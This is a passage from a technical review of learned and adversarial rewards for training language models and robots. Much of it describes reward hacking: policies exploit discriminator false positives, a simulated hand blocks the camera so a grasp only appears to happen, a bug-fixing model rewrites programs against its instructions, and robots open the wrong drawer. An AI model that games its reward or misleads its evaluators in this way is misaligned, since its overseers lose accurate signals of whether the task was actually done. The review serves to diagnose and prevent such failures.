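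Most of the text systems below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and rates answer $i$ by

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s},$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Only differences between answers to the same prompt count, so it doesn't matter if the discriminator scores some prompts higher than others.

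Good examples are also easier to find. Singh and colleagues had 80 photographs per task, while the text projects below use 40,000 published poems or 200,000 chatbot replies. The discriminator can start as a copy of the policy's network with a new output layer that returns a score, so it begins with what the policy has learned about language. Some discriminators write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

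Adversarial text generation worked poorly in the late 2010s because small models wrote sentences that a discriminator could easily spot as generated, and one score for a whole sentence gave little information about which words to change. Training was unstable, and the approach mostly fell out of favour once large language models arrived, as Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*.

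### Learning from worked solutions

The obvious way to reward reasoning is to label expert solutions positive and the policy's solutions negative, but a discriminator can then separate them by writing style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* changes the labels to prevent this:

- The positive examples are the expert solutions, plus any of the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert.
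- The alternatives are the policy's solutions with a different answer, plus expert solutions that the team damaged on purpose, for instance by flipping a plus sign or altering a number.

Separate buffers store recent positive and negative examples, and the discriminator trains on samples from both. It scores each token given the text before it, and the token's reward is the log-odds of that score, clipped to a fixed range. Clipping mattered little, as a small model solved 58% of school arithmetic problems both with rewards clipped at ±5 and with no clipping.

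The policy update averages the token rewards over the whole solution and credits every token equally, so it doesn't single out the step that went wrong. Scoring every token was also the least stable option. One 7-billion-parameter model reached 38.4% on the arithmetic problems when the discriminator scored every token and 85.8% when it scored only the last. According to the paper, scoring every token gives the discriminator more chances to be wrong, which makes the reward noisier.

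The table shows single-attempt accuracy, averaged over three language models, for the version that scores only the last token. Supervised fine-tuning, the text equivalent of behavioural cloning, trains the model to predict each next token of the expert solutions. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the final answer.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward | Verifiable reward |
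|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 71.1% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Mixed academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 49.7% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| Medical questions (MedReason) | 70.8% | 71.2% | 74.6% |

The learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine pairings of model and task, but nearly all of the average gain came from arithmetic. The verifiable reward did better in all nine.

The method also uses more supervision than "learning from demonstrations" suggests. To train the discriminator, it labels the policy's solutions by whether their answers match those in the demonstrations. The demonstrations in these datasets normally end in the correct answer, so this comparison is close to what a verifier does, although it affects the policy's reward only through the discriminator. When the team stopped using answer agreement to label solutions, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy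 on arithmetic fell from 56% to 31%.

These labels also keep the discriminator useful after training. They don't depend only on who wrote a solution, so a good solution's score needn't fall towards 0.5 as the policy improves. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat choosing one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The token scores can also help to locate mistakes. In the best case, the sharpest drop in reward came within seven tokens of a deliberately inserted error in 86% of solutions, compared with 56% by chance.

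### Comparing the expert's answer with the policy's

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) keeps the labels that record who wrote each answer but changes the discriminator's task. The discriminator receives a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons in writing, then either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. A single language model serves as both policy and discriminator.

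On the mathematics problems, the discriminator receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a mistake. It should therefore declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy receives 1 if the discriminator picks its answer as the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Without the tie option, a policy that matched the expert would receive 0 or 1 at random, so its reward would be very noisy. Removing the option lowered a small model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%.

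The table compares the method with supervised fine-tuning and a verifiable reward. In Countdown, the policy must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of harder mathematics problems. The poetry figure is how often GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to a published one on the same theme.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward | Verifiable reward |
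|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Mathematics suits this design unusually well. A problem normally has one right answer, and the expert answers in DeepMath are the reference answers, so if the policy's answer disagrees with the expert's, the policy's is wrong. A discriminator that picks out the expert's answer is therefore picking out the correct one. In poetry, a discriminator can easily tell a poem from the published one even when the poem is good. The poetry result also depends on one AI judge, and the rewards oscillated during training.

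The method needs no verifier, but each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with a verifiable reward, and Countdown needed more steps. The method also depends on a store of the policy's old answers. Without it, the policy kept returning to exploits that the discriminator no longer detected, and accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.4%, no better than supervised fine-tuning.

### Copying a model that returns only text

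Distillation trains a small "student" model to behave like a larger "teacher". When the teacher is a commercial product that returns text but no probabilities, the usual method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's replies, according to *SODA* (2026). A discriminator suits this problem well because resembling the teacher is the goal rather than a proxy for it.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained students on about 200,000 replies from GPT-5-Chat. Their discriminator gives each reply a score $D$ and learns by minimising

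$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big),$$

where $y_T$ and $y_S$ are the teacher's and student's replies to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. This is the formula for learning from human preferences, with the teacher's reply always the preferred one. The student's reward is $D(y_S)$.

GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where 50 means as good as its own reference answer. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 52.1 after adversarial training, while the teacher scored 51.7. The differences are small, but human raters also preferred the adversarially trained students in most comparisons. The supervised student shared more short phrases with the teacher than the adversarially trained student did but scored lower, which suggests it copied wording more than substance.

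The team also tried freezing the discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. With a co-trained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) improve the method by changing the alternatives. They prove that the best score is again the logarithm of the density ratio between the teacher's replies and the alternatives, plus a constant for each prompt, which GRPO cancels. Because the alternatives come from the student, the reward shifts every time the student changes. To steady the reward, they draw half of each discriminator batch from the student's replies over roughly the last 16 steps, much as *AMP* does with past motions.

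In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student currently does the reverse. The reward for A exceeds the reward for B by 2.77. If recent students gave each answer half the time, mixing in their replies shrinks the gap to 2.01. The smaller gap alone would not change training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales any gap between two values to the same size. The mixture matters when there are three or more kinds of answer, because it then changes the relative spacing of their rewards.

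Using old replies raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the original method, across two student models and three AI judges. The study also reran the original method, which beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and judge. Another team has therefore reproduced the original method's advantage, though it can be very small.

These discriminators are all trained from scratch for each teacher or set of demonstrations. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, instead pre-train one on text from many language models. It learns to give a higher score to a pair of answers from the same model than to a pair from different models. They then fine-tune it on answers that people have ranked. The discriminator scores a policy's answer by comparing it with a reference that shows the desired behaviour.

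The resulting 7-billion-parameter model agreed with human preferences on 85.5% of creative-writing comparisons, compared with 57.9% for an earlier reward model. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy on its score raised the policy's average over 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Some of the advantage may come from the reference answer, which a conventional reward model does not receive. The human rankings also help define the goal, so these results are weaker evidence for learning from examples alone.

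### Fixing bugs the way a person would

A program can pass every test and still be a poor bug fix. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to repair short Python programs, using unit tests as the reward. It passed more tests, but did so by rewriting programs from scratch, although its prompt told it not to. They then multiplied the test result by the score of a discriminator trained on human fixes:

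$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{tests pass}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

For bug fixing, $x$ is the problem and the buggy program, $y$ is the model's output, and $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input by removing the model's written reasoning and leaving the program. A fix that fails the tests gets no reward, even if it looks like a human wrote it.

Multiplying the correctness reward by the discriminator's score only works if that score is never negative. At $D=0.2$ the log-odds are −1.39, so a correct but odd-looking fix would earn less than a broken one, which earns 0. The team therefore used $D$ itself.

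Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and the edits were about as large as human ones. Training on the discriminator alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy, because the discriminator had learned what human fixes look like but not which ones work.

The combination also helped when the other reward was unreliable. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, it raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little cheating, while a policy trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the flaw. For stories, where the other reward was an AI judge's preference, the combination raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as measured by a different judge. The stories were also more varied than those from a policy trained on the first judge alone.

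### Playing chords with a live musician

Wu and colleagues used a discriminator for a similar purpose in music. Their policy plays chords to accompany a melody as a musician plays it, without knowing the next note. An earlier system, ReaLchords, learned this from a reward for chords that fit the melody, and found that it could score well by repeating a few simple chords. The new reward is

$$R=R_{\text{coherence}}+R_{\text{rules}}-\log(1-D(y)).$$

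The coherence term comes from models that evaluate whether chords and melody belong together. The rules penalise invalid output, long silences, stopping early and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. The discriminator compares the policy's chord sequence $y$ with sequences from real songs, without access to the melody. When the team gave it the melody as well, diversity and harmony both fell, perhaps because the discriminator began to memorise particular songs.

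To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead, Wu and colleagues train it in two phases:

1. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator gets one update for every five of the policy's.
2. After that, it gets an update only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1. A single sequence earns that much at a score of about 0.63.

The second phase lasted 800 policy updates, and the discriminator changed in only 27 of them. The policy trained on scores from a discriminator that stayed fixed for most of the run and was updated whenever the policy began to do too well.

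The table shows results from simulated performances with melodies from the test set and from a song collection that the policy was not trained on. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Chords from | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, unseen collection | Diversity, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
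| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| All rewards except the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| All rewards | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test set, the discriminator restored about two thirds of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed, and on the unseen collection about 40%, without reducing harmony. The gain held across three training runs and with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both versions also had a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, which is the usual protection against this kind of collapse but had not been enough to prevent it.

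Twelve experienced musicians then played with three unlabelled systems. They gave the new one the highest average ratings for matching their melody, adapting quickly and leaving them in control. Its advantages over ReaLchords in adaptation and control were statistically significant. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But ReaLchords had also trained on fewer songs and without an entropy bonus, and the musicians never tried the version that lacked only the discriminator, so their ratings support the system as a whole. The evidence for the discriminator's own contribution comes from the simulations.

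When the team removed the rules, the discriminator alone did not stop the policy from exploiting the remaining rewards by producing invalid chord sequences. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456 and did not increase diversity.

### Defining the goal or constraining another reward

In the bug-fixing and music experiments, another reward supplies the goal and the discriminator keeps the policy's output close to what people produce, which is much easier than defining the goal. The discriminator can give a low score to a complete rewrite even if it can't distinguish a working fix from a broken one, and to music that repeats the same two chords even if it can't detect the melody. The style reward for walking robots works the same way.

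The evidence for this constraining role is stronger. Both studies compare training with and without the discriminator, and both find that it makes outputs more natural with little or no loss in task performance. Smaller edits and more varied chords are partly to be expected from any reward for resembling people. The flawed checker is a harder test because the discriminator also improved true accuracy, which neither reward measured directly.

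When the discriminator defines the goal, results are best where resembling the examples nearly guarantees success, as in distillation or problems with one right answer. Even on those problems, a verifiable reward gave higher single-attempt accuracy in every comparison above. On poetry, where no verifier exists and the method would be most valuable, the main evidence is that GPT-5 preferred one poem in four. If even an imperfect check on the task is available, it is therefore better to use it as the main reward and add a discriminator than to rely on the discriminator alone.

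## How policies exploit discriminators

An image can score highly because it shows success or because the discriminator is wrong about it, and the policy receives the same reward either way. Training then reinforces whatever behavior earned the reward. If a mistake in the discriminator is easier to reach than the goal, the policy will tend to learn to exploit the mistake. The policy learns this through ordinary trial and error and needs no intent to deceive.

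### Only false positives pay

Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects mugs on the left half of the coaster. A policy that tries the left half gets little reward there and learns to use the right half, which does no harm. But images that the classifier wrongly accepts, such as those in which the arm hides the mug, get as much reward as real success, so training steers the policy back to them. For this reason, Singh and colleagues had a person check the highest-scoring images.

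In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared artificial judges that made only false positives with ones that made only false negatives. False positives lowered final scores more. They also proved that false positives, but not false negatives, loosen a bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best one. However, the judge's score only supplemented a true reward for reaching the goal. When a discriminator provides the only reward, false negatives matter more than they did here, because a discriminator that rejects everything gives the policy nothing to learn from.

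False positives can be severe enough that the predicted reward rises during training while the policy never completes the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) reports this result in five runs of a simulated robot nut-assembly task, scored by a frozen vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Such models often predict success too early, for example when the arm has only picked up the nut.

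Their remedy leaves the model alone and rewrites its instruction. A second model proposes new wordings, and the system tests each one on clips cut from a few demonstrations at every possible length. The judge should reject a clip that stops before the task is complete. Each wording receives the score

$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01\times\text{share of successes accepted}.$$

A perfect wording scores 1.01. A wording that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00, which is higher than the 0.99 for one that accepts every success but also 2% of the failures. The search can get stuck on these useless wordings, so the team repeats it from different starting points and keeps the best result. The chosen wordings led to better policies than other vision-language rewards did on a range of simulated tasks. But the clips all come from competent demonstrations, so they include many successful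 attempts that aren't finished yet and none of the odd states a policy might reach on its own.

### Why a low test error is weak protection

A classifier's test error, its average error on examples held back from training, covers only images that somebody collected, and a policy in training can move well beyond them. The harm can be written down. Let $r$ be the true reward for an outcome and $\hat r$ the learned one. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is best under $r$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that is best under $\hat r$. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is the true reward it loses compared with $\pi^*$. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the learned reward,

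$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,r-\hat r\,]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,\hat r-r\,].$$

The first term is how much the discriminator underrates the best behaviour, and the second is how much it overrates the behaviour that training produces. Test error is averaged over different outcomes from either term, so it can be tiny while the second term is as large as possible.

Suppose the mug classifier is right about 9,990 of 10,000 test images, and the other ten show the arm hiding the mug, which it scores as certain success. Its average error is 0.001. Suppose also that the best achievable policy puts the mug on the coaster in 95% of attempts, while the arm can hide the mug every time. The average learned reward is then 0.95 for the good policy and 1 for hiding the mug. A policy that maximises this reward never puts the mug on the coaster, so its regret is 0.95. If only one test image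 in 100,000 had shown a hidden mug, the measured error would have been a hundred times smaller, but the regret would have been the same.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues made the general point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), which *CriticHack* cites, that a learned reward can have low prediction error and still lead to high regret once a policy optimises it. Broader test coverage would help. If 30% of the test images had shown a hidden mug, an average error of 0.001 would have limited the average false score on those images to about 0.003, too little for hiding the mug to be worthwhile.

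In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the gap on three simulated robot tasks. They fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so they contained no human error. The table shows how often each learned reward ordered unseen pairs correctly and how often policies trained on it succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

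| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, not from the reinforcement learning. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth equals its absolute value, so the learned reward could use the signed distance instead. Behind the head, the signed distance keeps falling, which increased the reward, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

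Choosing the most accurate model would not reliably have helped. Tien and colleagues found that validation error was only weakly related to policy performance, and policies were sometimes worse when accuracy was higher.

### Poses that nobody photographed

The simplest way for a policy to exploit a discriminator is to reach states that are missing from the discriminator's training data. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker, and whose reward was the success probability given by a fixed classifier. The arm moved into a peculiar position for which the classifier returned a probability of 1.0, although the object never reached the marker.

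No negative example showed the arm in that position. The training objective does not determine the discriminator's output where there are neither examples nor alternatives, and some of those arbitrary outputs will be high. A policy that tries thousands of positions has a good chance of finding one. Singh notes that to prevent this in advance, the negative examples would have to cover every part of the space the robot could visit. That is feasible for a peg and a hole with an operator standing by, but hardly for a seven-jointed arm exploring on its own. The space of possible texts is even larger, and the student language model that drifted into 1,300-token replies under a frozen discriminator probably found an exploit of this kind.

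### What the camera cannot show

More data does not help if the image lacks the information needed to judge success. OpenAI reported that in the 2017 human-preference experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This fooled the human evaluators, who were comparing video clips. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

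A discriminator that receives only this camera's images has the same problem. If a real grasp and a fake one produce an identical image $x$, the discriminator must give both the same score, $p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. A policy that faked every grasp could reproduce the whole distribution of example images without the robot picking anything up. Every score would then be 0.5, which normally indicates a perfect match.

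Fixing this requires changing the discriminator's input. A second camera, a depth sensor or a force reading from the gripper would each distinguish the two cases here. The choice of camera view is therefore part of the reward design. A later section covers differences that no available judge can detect.

### Features that have nothing to do with the task

A co-trained discriminator's labels record only whether each image came from the demonstrator or the policy, so the discriminator can separate the two by the lighting, the background or a scratch on the gripper. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) explains why this gets worse as the policy improves. At first, the discriminator can also use differences in behavior, for example that only the demonstrator lifts a block. Once the policy lifts the block too, only the irrelevant differences remain.

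The experiments testing this used simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. A harder version added irrelevant blue and green blocks. A policy earned one point for each step on which the red block was raised, up to a maximum of 200.

The ordinary method reached about 165 with the red block alone, but only about 30 with the two extra blocks. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration without checking whether anything had been lifted. To confirm this, the team started the policy's practice attempts from the same block positions as the demonstrations. The discriminator could then no longer use the positions to tell the two apart, and performance improved a great deal. The ordinary discriminator also scored the demonstrations it had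 trained on close to 1, but scored 25 held-out demonstrations below 0.5.

Making the discriminator simpler or smoother isn't enough. The discriminator has to locate the red block to judge whether the arm has lifted it, and the same ability lets it locate the two extra blocks. Spectral normalisation helped slightly but still failed when the extra blocks were present.

The remedy relies on a set of images from which nobody could tell how well the task is going. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each attempt, before the arm has done anything useful. If the discriminator can tell demonstrations from the policy's attempts on those frames, it must be using something irrelevant. It therefore maximises

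$$G(\text{all frames})-\mathbb{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early frames}\ge\tfrac12\big]\,G(\text{early frames}),$$

where $G$ is the usual objective, the average log-probability of the correct label. Whenever the discriminator does better than guessing on early frames, the second term trains it to forget how.

With this change, the policy scored about 180 when the extra blocks were present. On the simpler task it scored about 155, slightly less than the ordinary method. The new method also needed randomly altered training images, such as crops and changes of brightness. Without them, its score with the extra blocks fell to about 10. Both methods also ended an attempt once the discriminator's score had stayed above that attempt's median for ten steps, which kept most successful frames out of the negatives.

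The early-frame test can detect a different background or gripper colour, but it may miss a difference that appears only later in the attempt, such as a shadow that falls across the table when the arm is raised.

Here the discriminator relies on where the blocks stood at the start, which no action can change, so it is a stretch to call this exploitation by the policy. The reward carries little information, and learning stalls. The outcome may be worse if the policy can influence the irrelevant feature. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the policy may then settle in states that match the demonstrations on that feature without doing anything meaningful.

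### Failures that look like progress

Some failed attempts resemble success in nearly every respect, with the arm moving smoothly and an object going somewhere sensible. *RoboReward* gives an example from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the Google model it tested as a judge. The robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gave the maximum score to an attempt that ended with the monkey held above the towel.

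*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* looked for the same weakness in rewards that measure how similar a video is to an instruction. The team reversed videos, cut them short, swapped the order of two sub-tasks or inserted "do not" into the instruction. The videos and instructions no longer matched, but their similarity scores stayed high. Under such a reward, a robot told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine can earn much of its reward just by picking up the tool. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, policies favored easy actions, such as walking in the right direction, over harder ones that needed precise timing.

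These failures are harder to screen out than a peculiar arm pose. A detector for unfamiliar images would miss them because they look like ordinary attempts. A half-trained policy also produces them by accident, so training can reinforce them from the start. They can become more common while the success rate rises, as wrong-object failures did in *CriticHack*. The next section covers how to measure them.

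### What co-training fixes

Retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest attempts works well against peculiar poses, because the discriminator soon stops rewarding them once they are common among the alternatives. Singh reports that on the pushing task, the co-trained classifier's probabilities correlated strongly with actual success, and the robot learned to push the object to the marker.

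Retraining the discriminator corrects a misleading score only after the policy has exploited it, and only for behaviour the policy has already tried. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that at any point in training, the discriminator is accurate on the examples and on the current policy's behaviour, but often arbitrary elsewhere. Each policy update can move the policy into that unexplored region, where the discriminator's scores may again be misleading.

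Co-training also can't supply a distinction that the examples lack. Suppose the coaster is on the left side of the table in every example photograph and every practice attempt. "Mug on the coaster" and "mug on the left" then describe the same images, and retraining can't separate them. If the coaster moves during practice but not in the photographs, the policy may lose reward for a correct placement, because no example shows a mug on the right. The example photographs therefore need to show the coaster in several places.

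Continuing to train the discriminator can make the reward unstable. The *NEAR* experiments trained a simulated humanoid to walk with an adversarial motion prior, then froze the policy and kept training the discriminator. The humanoid's rewards still varied widely, even though its behaviour was no longer changing. The paper's alternative learns a fixed reward from the recorded motions before the policy starts training. Training can evidently often cope with a shifting reward, however. Across six motions, the adversarial method had the lower average pose error on four, the fixed reward on one, and they tied on walking. The fixed reward came closer to the recorded speed in walking and running.

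*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) proves a more basic result about generative adversarial imitation learning. If the objective includes an entropy bonus, training does not stay at a perfect match with the expert, even if it starts there and has unlimited data and perfectly flexible networks. This happens because the bonus adds randomness, as in the earlier mug example.

Without the bonus, training can settle at the perfect match, but it may still circle around it or never get there, and the bonus is useful for exploration. *C-GAIL* instead adds a term that pulls the discriminator's output towards ½, and proves that training then converges in a simplified one-step problem if it starts close enough to the perfect match. On five simulated control tasks, the term sped up learning and reduced the oscillations.

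### From symptom to cause

A discriminator may be almost always right early in training because the policy is still poor, a problem that *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) calls discriminator saturation. It may also have found a shortcut in the background. The first few frames of each attempt help to separate these explanations, because a poor policy has not yet had time to do anything badly. If the discriminator can use those frames to tell the sources apart, a shortcut is the more likely explanation, and smoothing the discriminator's output or training it more slowly is unlikely to be enough.

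| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but nobody sees a success | False positives, often in unfamiliar states | Watch the highest-scoring attempts |
| Attempts look successful on camera, but the object hasn't moved | The image hides what matters | View the same attempts from another angle or with another sensor |
| Training demonstrations score far above held-back ones | The discriminator has memorised particular recordings | Start some practice attempts from the demonstrations' starting positions |
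| Discriminator accuracy stays near 100% | A policy far from the examples, or an irrelevant feature | Measure accuracy on the first few frames alone |
| Success rises, but so does one particular mistake | A failure that looks like progress | Count failures by type and compare their average scores |
| Good attempts earn almost nothing | False negatives, or successes among the negatives | Score some attempts that a person has confirmed as successes |
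| Performance improves, collapses and recovers | The reward is shifting, or old exploits are returning | Score one fixed set of saved attempts with each saved discriminator |
| The policy loiters or ends its attempts early | The sign of the reward | Train with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5 |

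## Testing a learned reward before and during training

Before training a robot on a learned reward, people usually check that the reward model scores successful recordings above failed ones. During training, they usually check that the policy succeeds more often. *CriticHack*, an October 2026 study of frozen reward models, describes rewards that passed both checks even though the robots trained on them learned to open the wrong drawer.

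### The wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm doesn't open the middle drawer far enough and pulls the upper one out more than 20 mm further. The simulator records the drawers' true positions, so the team could classify every attempt without using the reward model. The reward model receives only eight camera frames and the instruction.

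The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and wasn't very good. The team trained five copies of it with Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward, and five with true completion, which is how far open the middle drawer ends up. Each run used 5,040 practice attempts. The team tested every policy from the same 512 simulated starting conditions. They then ran the starting policy and three trained policies per reward on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

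| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and did not significantly change wrong-object failures (up 1.6, with a margin of 3.6). On the real arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The two rewards' wrong-object rates on the arm differed by a statistically significant 14.2 points, but 120 trials are too few to confirm that Robometer raised success.

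Even the rise in simulated success overstates the improvement. In a larger set of eight Robometer runs, the robot also pulled the upper drawer open in about half of the extra successes.

RoboReward had a similar effect. Training on it raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. Robometer's published training recipe, which includes a penalty for each step, raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1. In a related set of simulated attempts, the recipe's success signal fired on 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, and it fired about 60 steps earlier on the failures, so opening the wrong drawer avoided more of the penalty. Robometer produced no false successes in the earlier bowl experiment, but that result evidently did not carry over to drawers.

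### How a good accuracy figure hides this

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1 and random scores get 0.5. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which most people would accept, but it was 0.539, barely above chance, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

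Both figures can be right because the AUROC is an average over all pairs of one success and one failure. Let $S$ stand for successes, $W$ for wrong-object failures, $N$ for other failures and $F$ for all failures. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, then

$$A_{S,F}=\lambda A_{S,W}+(1-\lambda)A_{S,N}.$$

The 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so $\lambda$, the share of failures that involved the wrong object, is 72/424, or about 17%. Solving for the last term gives $(0.850-0.17\times0.539)/0.83$, or about 0.91, and the team measured 0.914. Most of the other failures made little progress, and Robometer easily scored them below the successes.

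With this mix of failures, the overall AUROC depends little on how Robometer ranks wrong-object failures. It would still have been about .76 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, and .93 if it had ranked them all below. A second starting policy had already trained on learned rewards. Across its attempts and those of policies trained from it, the overall AUROC was .813, but successes scored higher than wrong-object failures only 37% of the time.

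The team also rescored the drawer videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores all fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged .75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged .60. Robometer's score reflects whether a drawer has opened, but depends very little on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher under this instruction, but only slightly.

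Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on mismatched instructions and found that its rewards matched unseen videos with their instructions better than competing models' rewards did. But it is much easier to distinguish a video of a drawer from one of a towel than to distinguish videos of two drawers in the same cabinet. *CriticHack* recommends training on examples of the same action applied to another object in the same scene.

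Value-order correlation, another accuracy measure, can be high even when a model ignores the video. It measures how closely a model's progress score follows elapsed time in successful videos, and Robometer scored .94 on recordings from unfamiliar scenes. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues, a different team, benchmarked 27 evaluators on 1,117 real-robot videos and included a control that returned only the elapsed time. The control scored a perfect 1.000, higher than any real evaluator.

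### Which outcomes grow during training

Rising success also did not prevent wrong-object failures from becoming more likely, because training shifted probability from low-scoring failures to both successes and wrong-object failures. A short derivation shows when this happens.

Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so a large $\beta$ means weak optimisation. The best policy reweights every possible attempt $\tau$ by its reward:

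$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Let $p_0(c)$ be the share of the starting policy's attempts that end in outcome $c$. After training, the share is

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1+r/\beta$. Writing $\bar r_c$ for the mean reward of outcome $c$ and $\bar r$ for the mean over all attempts, this gives

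$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left[1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right].$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common when its mean reward is above the average for all attempts, even if it scores lower than success. On the drawer task, the mean reward was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 for all attempts, so successes and wrong-object failures should grow at almost the same relative rate. The other failures must have averaged about .18, so they should become less common.

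Ranking successes slightly above wrong-object failures helps only under very strong optimisation. If every attempt scored exactly its group's average, lowering $\beta$ would first raise wrong-object failures from 14% of attempts to a peak of about 37%, after which successes would begin to displace them. Wrong-object failures would drop to about 4% only at $\beta=0.01$, where the policy would have moved very far from its starting point.

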